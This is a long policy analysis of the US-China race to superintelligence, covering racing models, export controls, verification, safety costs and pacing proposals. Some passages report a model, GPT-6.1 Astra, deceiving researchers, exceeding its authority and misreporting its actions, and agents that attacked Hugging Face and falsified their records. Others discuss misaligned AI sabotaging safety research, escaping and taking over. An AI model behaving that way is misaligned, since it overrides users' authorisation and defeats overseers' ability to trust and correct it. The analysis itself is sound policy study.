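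A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are equally capable. If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

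Applying these formulas to two equally capable states, with σ at 0.1, gives the following chances:

| Choices | Your safe win | Rival's safe win | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| You race, rival pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| You pause, rival races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose the winner takes everything, so a rival's safe win amounts to domination. If the rival pauses, racing lowers the chance of domination by about 32 percentage points and raises the chance of loss of control by 12. By the break-even rule, pausing is better if loss of control is more than about 2.6 times as bad as domination. If the rival races, joining the race lowers the chance of domination by 27 points and raises the chance of loss of control by less than 3, because most of that risk is already present. Pausing is then better only if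 loss of control is at least about 10 times as bad as domination.

These thresholds change when one state is ahead. Roussel and colleagues name four possible "worlds" after what the two states end up doing. The table shows how bad loss of control must be, as a multiple of how bad domination is, for each world to arise. The last column is for a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

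| World | What the states do | Equal capability | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 2.6 | Below 2.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 2.6 to 10 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not arise | 2.4 to 4.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 10 | Above 4.6 |

In Preemption, the objection fails for each government individually, because racing lowers its expected harm. But both would do better if both paused, so the race is collectively self-defeating, and they have reason to seek an agreement that changes the incentives.

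In the world of Trust, the strength of the objection depends on how likely a state thinks its rival is to pause. If loss of control is six times as bad as domination, a state should pause when it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its equally capable rival will do the same. If the rival is certain to race, the state should race too.

Subversion is the most interesting case for the United States because the objection holds for the leader even though the follower is racing. In the model, a clear leader that pauses still wins about 62 per cent of the time and cuts the chance of loss of control from 15 per cent to under 6 per cent. The follower has much less to lose by racing, so the objection would not persuade its government. Experts put the United States only a few months ahead of China, and nobody knows whether that counts as a large or small gap in the model.

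In Safe Harmony, the objection holds for both states. If they are equally capable, each should pause even if it knows the other will race. If one is well ahead, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should pause because the leader has.

### How much the model can establish

Someone who thinks an uncontrolled ASI would probably mean extinction, and that domination would probably end one day, could easily put the ratio above 10. For that person, the model supports restraint even against an equal rival that races anyway. But the figure of 10 depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

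The most important assumption is the 15 per cent risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI, not how much of it racing would cause. The model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, so it attributes all of the danger to racing, which defenders of racing dispute. If a careful developer still had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and racing gave the same speed advantage, a state evenly matched with a racing rival should pause only if losing control were at least about 30 times as bad as domination.

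Greater uncertainty has an equally large effect in the other direction. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold from about 10 to about 3.2, because a state that pauses then has a better chance of winning anyway. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all. But in their formulas one state always builds ASI, even if both pause, so σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to a careful race than to a halt. A real halt would also postpone both the danger and whatever good ASI might do.

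Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite the 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park later that year. These signatures show concern, but they are little evidence of how much danger a government would accept to avoid losing to a rival. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

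### A model in which restraint never pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives defenders of racing a stronger result. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

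Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, accelerating raises the expected benefit by 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a trust dilemma if *c* is 3.

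In this model, the objection does not hold if the rival accelerates anyway. In the example, a country can then expect 6 − *c* if it accelerates too and 4 − *c* if it does not. Because *c* is subtracted either way, accelerating is better however large *c* is, even if it stands for human extinction.

The two models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates all the danger, so a second adds none. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on who wins, so a careful country lowers it by sometimes winning. The second assumption seems to fit loss of control better, since an ASI built carefully should be less likely to escape than one built in haste. The first fits some other dangers better. For example, a war that began because one country was racing could harm both, however careful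 the other had been.

Both models end when the first system arrives, which may make them too favourable to racing. If two racing countries each built an ASI with an independent 15 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 28 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if one country held back and never built one. Roussel and colleagues list this as a possible extension of their model.

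Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems far off, because the countries still have much to gain from ordinary AI and each can threaten to accelerate later if the other cheats. As AGI comes closer, the reward for winning matters more and the threat matters less. If that is right, an agreement will be harder to reach the longer governments wait. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that counting dangers that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

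### Is China racing to ASI?

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the reply rests on a false picture of China. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The American government has even loosened its restrictions on advanced chip sales to China by allowing conditional exports of Nvidia's H200, which is hard to explain if it believes the two countries are competing for a decisive weapon.

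Chinese companies' behaviour offers some further support. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites the bank JPMorgan's assessment that recent Chinese models came close to the American frontier while remaining free to download. A state that expected ASI to bring military supremacy would have reason to keep such models to itself. However, a company that is behind may also give models away to win customers, and China could stop allowing this once its laboratories caught up.

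Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics cite announcements by Chinese executives. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban on superintelligence, points to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, who has set out a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, which is also evidence of a determined effort to keep up.

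This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build ASI and that China wants to stay close behind the United States. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government has decided to build ASI first, or would continue alone if the United States stopped. Copying a leader's advances takes fewer resources than making them independently, so a country that relies on copying would probably slow down if the leader did. If so, American racing could bring a Chinese ASI closer by giving China more to copy.

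However, the defender's reply needs only a Chinese developer that would eventually build ASI without adequate safeguards, not a government determined to win. A company seeking profits might do this without orders from Beijing. The Chinese government's relative calm today is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that it will mobilise once it grasps the stakes. But that mobilisation might be a response to an American race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that a race is under way.

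American calls for restraint have not obviously reassured China either. Ma Jihua, one of the Chinese experts Qi interviewed, thinks that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips for China when he appealed for a slowdown. He himself said the "toughest dilemma" was that China might not slow down too. Experts quoted in a state newspaper are unlikely to contradict their government, so their remarks are a poor guide to what it would privately accept. But the remarks do suggest that China would look for proof of American restraint before offering its own.

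### The incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments took a small step towards cooperation when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government's statement calls it an AI dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

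In mid-November the U.S.-China alert channel was still in development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. An earlier EconoTimes article, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), mentions a plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

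A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack, and could give the other time to protect its networks. Zhang and Du defend this kind of narrow cooperation because neither benefit requires the countries to trust each other or slow down. But a country can send a warning only after a developer notices that something is wrong, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The hotline also does not limit what either country may build or let either check on the other. It is therefore evidence that China will discuss the danger, but not that it would hold back.

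### Are there alternatives to racing?

Even if China would race regardless, racing fails the necessity condition if a less harmful alternative would avert the combined threat of domination and loss of control about as well as racing would. The alternative does not have to be certain to work, since racing is not certain to work either.

Defenders of racing should find export controls the easiest alternative to accept. By denying China advanced chips, the United States could slow its rival instead of speeding itself up, without giving up any safety rules at home. The main doubt is whether the controls can hold China back for long enough. They do not prevent the theft of finished models, and the American government has itself weakened them. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build ASI on widely available hardware.

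Strict controls might also provoke the conflict they are meant to avoid. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The ruling was one person's judgement in a game with 12 players, so it is a reason to think about how China would respond but is only weak evidence of how likely an invasion would be.

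**Deterrence**, if it worked, would stop even a rival that was determined to race, so it would not depend on Chinese goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each country threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to build ASI for itself. The main doubt is whether anyone would believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues think that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing the data centres of a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, but by then it might be too late. Countries also cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so one might attack by mistake or fail to notice the other's attempt to build ASI.

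**A verified agreement** would do most to reduce the danger, because it could stop both countries from building ASI before they knew how to control it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman believe that ASI could be an exception, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a country could keep its military AI in other buildings. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add further checks.

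The main doubt is whether inspectors could tell an ASI project from ordinary commercial AI. The largest data centres already serve paying customers, and the same companies might reach ASI by improving the products they sell. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips. They also expect countries to have little reason to cheat, since in a trust dilemma a country wants to race only if it thinks its rival is racing. If the situation is instead a prisoner's dilemma, each country would cheat whenever it could get away with it, and inspections would have to be much better.

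Some measures would help even if China refused every agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. For the same reason, the United States could publish its methods for aligning AI, though safer methods might encourage a rival to go ahead sooner. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. That would make a rival's lead less dangerous, though it might be little protection against a rival with ASI.

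None of these alternatives is sure to work against a rival that races regardless, and a defender of racing can reasonably doubt that any one of them would protect the country as well as winning would. But a government can combine them. Export controls could give it time to negotiate, and the threat of sabotage could discourage cheating on an agreement. Racing would make some of these alternatives harder, especially an agreement, because China would have less reason to believe in American restraint. A government that has not seriously offered China a verifiable agreement does not know that China would refuse one, so it cannot yet claim that racing is necessary.

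## Can a country stay ahead and stay safe at the same time?

The objection to racing applies only if a country has to give up some safety to gain speed. Many people who want the United States to win deny that it has to. Some would build a lead and use part of it for safety work. Others think precautions slow a country too little to affect who wins, or even speed it up. If one of these replies is right, the emergency argument is no reason to remove precautions, and people who fear China could support the same policy as people who fear losing control of AI.

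### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner hoped that a country far enough ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment before its rivals caught up. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei similarly suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate.

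Speeding up would leave less time to be careful, so Amodei preferred to widen the gap by holding China back with export controls on chips. He still expected the United States to need to speed up somewhat, and he warned that the approach "may be futile".

However large the American lead over China is, somebody has to decide to use it to slow down, and no single company can do that alone. A company two years ahead of China might be only weeks ahead of another American company, which would overtake it if it paused for six months. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that it thinks is missing.

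A government could make all its companies slow down together, but people would warn it that China was about to catch up. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that the government would resist this pressure, since the United States kept building up its missiles after finding that the missile gap was in its favour. A government's promise to use its lead to slow down would be easier to believe if it announced in advance how much of the lead it would give up and what evidence would make it slow down.

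A lead large enough to give a country time for safety work could also provoke the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. Bauschard warns that China might see the lead Americans consider a safety margin as a sign that it is running out of time to act.

### How much do safety rules cost?

Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten does not depend on anyone's willingness to slow down. He calculates that safety rules are too cheap to decide the race:

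1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.
2. The main American safety bills of 2025 would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar testing on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year.
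3. He allows $25 million for a company to run such tests itself. Training a model such as GPT-6 probably costs $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing adds at most a thousandth.
4. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the cost to about 1 per cent. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.
5. A burden of 2 per cent would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

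Alexander does not convert this loss into time, but his figures allow us to do so. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to a country's lead. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, a burden that divides the advantage by *k* shortens the lead by log₁₀(*k*) × one to two years. For a 2 per cent burden, *k* is 1.02 and its logarithm is about 0.009, so the loss is three to six days. The table applies the same formula to heavier burdens and to chip sales to China, which Alexander fears could cut the American advantage to about twofold.

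| Change | Advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adds 2 per cent to costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety adds 10 per cent to costs | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Safety takes a quarter of computing power | 7.5 times | 1.5 to 3 months |
| Safety takes half of computing power | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Large chip sales to China | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row supports Alexander's complaint that some people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race, including David Sacks, also support chip exports that would set the United States back far more in the race than those rules would. Defenders of exports answer that selling China chips discourages it from learning to make its own. Alexander thinks China would buy the chips and learn to make its own anyway.

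The tenfold advantage is plausible but not secure. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its restrictions. The government has instead relaxed some of them, as the H200 sales show.

A lead of one to two years is harder to accept, because most estimates put Chinese models only a few months behind. Chinese companies seem to offset part of their chip shortage by copying American advances. But the rules don't take up a larger share of a shorter lead. By the formula, a 2 per cent burden reduces any lead produced by a tenfold advantage by less than 1 per cent, which is less than a day if the lead is three months.

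The figure of 1 or 2 per cent is the most doubtful, because it measures the burden of rules that legislators were considering in 2025, and keeping control of an ASI might take much more. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies might have to use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety research and 70 per cent for serving customers, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. A company that now uses half its computing power for development would have to cut that share to a tenth of its current size, which on Alexander's figures would use up the whole lead.

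Alexander concedes that much stronger rules might one day slow the United States substantially. He shows that the rules of 2025 were cheap to follow. This was largely because they required companies to look for dangers and report them. A company that finds a danger may have to delay or abandon a model, which can cost far more than the test.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two related models a few weeks later. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

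GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at working without human help. But Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

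OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers may have waited about a month longer than planned for an improved model. A month is a third of a three-month lead, and more than 30 times what a 2 per cent burden would take from it.

The loss to the United States was probably smaller than the loss to OpenAI. Other American companies could still release their models, and OpenAI could keep learning from a model it did not sell. The country would lose more if a safety standard held back every leading American company at once, or stopped them from using a failed model for their own research.

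The decision is also evidence that competition doesn't always override caution, since OpenAI gave up a planned release during a fierce commercial race. But OpenAI already had a strong new model on sale, and the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had shown what a badly behaved agent could do. A company that had fallen behind with nothing else to sell might have decided differently.

### Can competition raise standards?

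Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can push companies towards safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors then have reasons to copy it. He does not use the term to mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that skimps on safety gains speed and loses no staff or customers. If people did leave careless companies,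 those companies would gain less by skimping on safety.

There is some sign that companies follow one another's example. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. However, his claim about recruits rests on his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company is a good influence on its competitors.

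Amodei also admits a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic might therefore raise its competitors' standards while leaving everyone less time to meet them. We would have to compare these two effects to know whether the strategy has reduced the risk, and nobody has measured either.

A more basic criticism is that companies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. Karpf agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is worried about this but not enough to delay the share sale. That doesn't refute the argument, since a company can profit from a practice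 that also makes people safer. But a race to the top gives a company little reason to choose safety when it conflicts with profit.

The pressure is also weaker across national borders. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government centre found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern misuse by people, not loss of control, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises. Still, they suggest that the example of good American practice has not been enough to spread it to China.

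Finally, competition rewards companies for what recruits and customers can see. They can see whether a company publishes a safety policy, but not whether the policy would be enough to control an ASI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Every company could match the safety standard of the best one, and that standard could still be too low.

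### Can AI do the safety research?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of the safety research. If AI can speed up research that makes AI more capable, it might also speed up research on alignment, on testing how dangerous a system is, and on ways to agree on limits and enforce them. The best time for this would be when systems can help a great deal but can't yet overpower the people using them.

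If he is right, a short lead could be worth more than it seems. Suppose AI systems let researchers do alignment work ten times as fast. Three months would then produce as much as 30 months of today's research. But if the same systems made capabilities advance ten times as fast, developers would reach a dangerous level ten times sooner, and the gain would disappear. Safety research has to speed up more than capabilities research, so developers must direct most of the AI labour to safety, or slow down while their systems are at the most useful stage.

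A country with far more computing power than its rival might be able to do both. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, suggests that democracies could devote as much to capabilities as their adversary does and put the rest into safety. With a tenfold advantage, the United States could in principle use nine-tenths of its computing power for safety and still keep pace. He warns, though, that once AI has automated the research, progress might be so fast that even cutting the computing power for capabilities by a factor of five or ten would gain little time.

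The most serious difficulty is that people would have to trust the systems doing the work. Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems already show some deception. If a misaligned system helped to align its successor, it might pass on its own goals or hide a flaw in its results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their records, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions. Researchers cannot safely hand such systems their work unless they can check the results.

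Checking alignment research may be easier than doing it, just as a mathematician can verify a proof she could not have found. But much alignment research has no equivalent of a proof. A method that seems to work in experiments on today's systems may fail on a more capable system.

AI Futures proposes letting companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research, partly to delay when a model could sabotage the work or align the next model to itself. This would also deprive researchers, including those working on safety, of the most capable assistants. AI Futures would ideally exempt safety research, but acknowledges that companies might abuse an exemption because much research improves both safety and capabilities.

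### Are safer systems more useful?

Some precautions may help a country win because nobody wants to rely on a machine that ignores its instructions. A hospital will not use an AI agent it cannot trust with patients' records, however capable the agent is. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failures, such as exceeding its authority, that would have been faults in a commercial product even if they posed no wider danger.

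This matters for the race because, according to Alexander, China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. It accepts that its models may be a year or two less advanced, but plans to install them in factories, robots and weapons while the best American models answer questions from data centres. If people trust American models more, they may adopt them sooner. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) makes a similar point with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

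Alexander gives other reasons to think that safety rules might increase the American lead. Security that stops an AI system from escaping a data centre also helps to keep Chinese spies out. Devices that report the location of chips would make the chips harder to smuggle. Rules that prevent a small disaster might also prevent a public panic that would lead to much harsher rules. These benefits do not need to be large to outweigh a cost of 1 or 2 per cent.

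Customers reward safety only when they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction. A company could therefore make its products more reliable in ordinary use while doing little about the risk of losing control, which is the danger that matters most in the race.

Some precautions would also make systems less useful. AI Futures mentions designs that keep an AI system's reasoning understandable to people but reduce its performance somewhat. It also describes a scenario in which companies agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. Using them would cancel a tenfold advantage in computing power. Developers can fix many everyday faults without losing speed, but safety and speed might conflict when developers are trying to control systems more capable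 than themselves.

### How large is the American lead?

Several of these replies assume the United States has time to spare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long it takes models that anyone can download to match the best models that companies sell access to. The best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score on an index of benchmarks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

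The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the model on 4 November. By this measure, the gap grows by one day every day until a new Chinese model replaces the last one, so the figure depends on release dates. It also leaves out models that companies have not released. American laboratories may have stronger models in private, but Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories also seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. The true gap could be larger or smaller.

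Other estimates are a little higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts downloadable models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, judging by how long a task each can complete. The ability of downloadable models was also doubling faster, every 3.9 months compared with 5.5 for closed models. Treasury Secretary Bessent denied in April that China was rapidly closing the gap, but according to telecomlive's summary of a Bloomberg report, he acknowledged that the American lead might be only three to six months.

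AI Futures estimates the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If the American companies stopped, China would have less to copy and would advance at roughly half its usual speed.

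| Estimate | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese downloadable model against best public models | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Downloadable models against closed ones | 4.4 months |
| Bessent, April 2026 | American advantage over China | 3 to 6 months |
| AI Futures, August 2026 | American lead in capabilities | 4 to 8 months |
| AI Futures, August 2026 | Time for China to catch up if the US halted | About 12 months |
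| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lead possible with tighter chip controls and less distillation | 12 to 24 months |

Bauschard questions whether a single number can describe a lead. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses more AI in its factories, and in a conflict the important advantage is a specific ability that the other side cannot counter. The point is fair, but ASI is supposed to be better at nearly everything, so general measures of capability are still relevant to who might build it first.

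### Slowing down alone

If a country with a three-month lead slowed down while China kept its pace, it would gain at most three months, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gaining the full three months would use up its lead. If it used only a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's example from 2025, it would gain about three weeks.

Greenblatt puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 per cent. He thinks it would still be about 20 per cent in a case he considers optimistic, where Anthropic is the leading developer and has a three-month lead. He expects the risk to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, if the developer used it well. These are one researcher's judgements, and others would give much lower figures, but they offer little reassurance about the present lead.

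The United States is also in a weaker position than the developer in his example. Its best company may be three months ahead of China but much less than three months ahead of its nearest American competitor. Unless the American companies slow down together, none of them can use even those three months.

AI Futures is more hopeful about what the United States could do alone. To illustrate its proposals, it supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could cut this to around 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of China. By the break-even rule, if domination by China were as bad as a takeover, racing at full speed would be better only if it reduced the chance of domination by more than 35 percentage points. On these figures, slowing down unilaterally is well worth doing, though the remaining 40 per cent risk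 is appalling. Someone who thought slowing down would cut the risk of takeover only from 5 per cent to 3 would have much less reason to accept any added risk of domination.

AI Futures also argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That option makes slowing down alone less risky, but the United States would have to know how good China's unreleased models were. It might also have to resume racing when AI systems were more powerful and mistakes more dangerous.

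The timing of a slowdown also matters. Extra months are more useful when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research, and when the risk of losing control is highest. But a government that waits for that stage may recognize it too late or change its mind about slowing down. AI Futures therefore recommends trying a moderate slowdown now.

Poor security could make any lead almost worthless, since China could steal an advanced American model soon after its developers finished it. In that case, slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead when systems reached superhuman levels, which is one of the few ways a slowdown might lengthen a lead.

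### Amodei's pacing plan

"Pacing" is Amodei's word for the slowdown, short of a halt, that he called for in September 2026. His plan tries to gain more time without giving up the lead. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
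2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

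The first step would not slow anyone down, but it would let companies check that the others were keeping to a later agreement. In the second, American companies would slow down together, so none would lose ground to another. Bauschard explains that they would slow only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, to keep the country ahead. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. In November he added an outline of legislation.

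Karpf thinks the proposals fail in the details. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have power because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators invited by a company can report a broken promise but can't make the company keep it. A law could give them that power, and Amodei calls on governments to require other companies to take the first step.

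If companies may slow down only by the size of the lead, and the lead is about three months, the plan's second step cannot provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Tighter export controls might widen the lead to 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes, but they would take time to work, and Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. Unless the lead widens in time, companies can get the extra time only if China slows down too.

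China might slow down even without an agreement. *America First* suggests that if foreign laboratories' progress depends on the public capabilities of American models, American companies might be able to slow the frontier and keep their lead by coordinating only among themselves. The essay presents this as speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. AI Futures makes a similar assumption in its estimate that slowing down unilaterally could gain at most about a year.

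### Slowing down together

An agreement with China to slow down together would let the United States spend more time on safety than its lead alone allows, without giving up its advantage. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and both countries halve their speed. Researchers then have twice as long to study each stage of development, and China needs six months, instead of three, to reach the current American level.

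AI Futures thinks international agreements could provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time. Given the current lead, only this kind of slowdown is likely to provide all the time Amodei wants, but it depends on each country being able to verify that the other is complying.

An agreement to slow down would also carry a danger that slowing alone mostly avoids. During a long slowdown, both countries might accumulate computing power that they were not allowed to use to make AI more capable. If the agreement then collapsed, they could use all of it at once, and the race that followed might be faster than the one they had stopped. AI Futures has therefore proposed that the parties be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement fails.

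## Which rules can be dropped without adding to the danger?

The objection to racing applies to dropping safety-critical constraints, which are rules or practices whose removal raises the chance of a catastrophe. It does not apply to dropping red tape, which slows development without lowering that chance. Someone who fears both Chinese rule and an uncontrolled ASI should want to get rid of red tape quickly, but must first work out which rules are red tape. Labels such as "barrier" and "safeguard" are little help, because people choose them according to whether they want to abolish a rule or keep it.

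### A test for safety-critical constraints

Three questions help to sort the rules:

1. What failure does the rule guard against?
2. Would removing it raise the chance of a catastrophe?
3. Could people get the same protection faster?

A rule's defenders have to name the danger it guards against. An environmental review of a new power station guards against dirty air and damaged land, which are real harms but not the catastrophes at issue here. The review is red tape in this narrow sense, but it still has value. The power station's neighbours can still object to breathing its fumes, and the government would have to show that the benefit justified the harm.

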